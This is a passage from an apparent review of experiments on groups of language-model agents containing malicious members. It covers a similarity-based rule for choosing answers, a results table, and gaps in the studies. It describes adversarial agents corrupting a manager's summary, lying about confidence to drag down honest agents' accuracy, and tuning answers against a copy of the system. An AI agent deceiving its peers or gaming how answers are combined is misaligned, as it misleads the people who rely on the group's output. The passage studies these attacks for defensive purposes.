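| 100 | 2 | 9.1 | 10 times as high |
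| 100 | 20 | 10.9 | 10 times as high |
| 100 | 49 | 225 | 10 times as high |

Adding 90 honest agents to a group with two malicious ones barely improves C², and it makes the maximum chance of failure under the guarantee ten times as high. The factor m accounts for the chance that at least one honest answer is poor, which grows with the number of honest answers. The higher maximum doesn't prove that larger groups do worse in practice.

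The guarantee is also weak unless honest answers are very good. Suppose two of ten agents are malicious, and a designer wants to be 99% sure that the chosen answer has a similarity of at least 0.5 to the correct one. Under the formula, each honest answer must then have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a similarity below about 0.95.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rule did much better than this. They used 500 tasks from five fields, including law and finance, and put two malicious agents in a group of ten. When a manager summarised the ten answers, the attackers made the final answer wrong in 61% of the news tasks, even though they didn't know the honest agents' answers, the manager's model or how the manager combined answers. With the similarity rule, attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attackers knew all three and designed their answers to defeat the rule.

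The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the tasks and reference answers and judged whether attacks had succeeded. Claude Opus 5 checked the reference answers, but mistakes that both models make could have gone unnoticed. Answers can also be similar in meaning and still be wrong. For example, two payment instructions can be almost identical except for the amount. If most honest agents share a misconception, the rule will probably select it.

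### The results side by side

The table brings together the main results from these studies. The percentages in the third column show the corrupted share of the group.

| Study | Honest agents | Corrupted agents | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4 to 16, Qwen3-8B or 14B | None | 600 runs | Valid agreement in 41.6% of runs |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 8, Qwen3-14B | 1 to 4 (11% to 33%) | 25 runs per setting | Most failures were runs without a decision |
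| Anand and Pappas | 15, Llama 3.2 3B | 2 or 4 (12% or 21%) | 10 runs per setting | Agreement in 0% to 80% of runs, or 90% to 100% with a filter |
| Zheng and colleagues, stated confidence | 1, GPT-4o mini | 6 weaker models (86%) | 10 questions per task | 90% right on one task, 30% on the other |
| Zheng and colleagues, trained classifier | 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 weaker models (86%) | 10 questions per task | 100% right on both tasks |
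| Lee and colleagues | 6, GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 1 (14%) | 30 questions | Average accuracy fell to 14.3% with stated confidence, and stayed at 69.5% with receiver-side scoring |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 (43%) | One mathematics contest | Honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with stated confidence, and to 93% with receiver-side scoring |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 to 4, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o | 1 (20% to 50%) | 50 to 164 items per task | Scores fell by 5.5 to 23.7 points |
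| Jo and Park | 8 evaluators, various models | Up to 7 evaluators (47%) | 1 question | Right answer with up to 6 corrupted evaluators |
| Wang and colleagues | 8, six models | 2 (20%) | 500 tasks | Attacks almost never succeeded against the similarity rule |

The share of corrupted agents poorly predicts the outcome. One lying agent out of seven did more harm in Lee and colleagues' test than six weak models did in Zheng and colleagues' test, because the lying agent exploited the rule for combining answers. Changing that rule raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 69.5% against the same kind of adversary.

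### What the experiments left out

Most of these studies used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The exceptions are Wang and colleagues' tests and Lee and colleagues' test with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's capability could matter a great deal in the number game, where Qwen3-14B succeeded four times as often as Qwen3-8B. A current model might agree far more reliably without any filter. Most of the adversaries were no more capable than the honest agents, and a more capable adversary might do more damage.

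The samples were often too small to establish that a group is safe. If a group succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 72% (at the 95% confidence level). If it succeeds in 30 out of 30, the rate could still be as low as 89%. A designer who can accept one failure in 1,000 would need thousands of runs, and those runs would have to include the attacks the group will face.

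Nearly all the adversaries followed a fixed plan, such as pushing towards an extreme or always claiming full confidence. Wang and colleagues' attackers were the main exception, since they improved their answers by testing them on a copy of the system. None of the adversaries in these experiments sent conflicting messages to different members.

The tasks were also short, ending once the agents had answered a question or settled on a number. The agents had no shared files for a corrupted member to alter, and no money or machines for it to misuse. The studies that added adversaries step by step kept the method of attack the same. The number at which a group failed therefore applies only to that attack, and a better one might have needed fewer adversaries.
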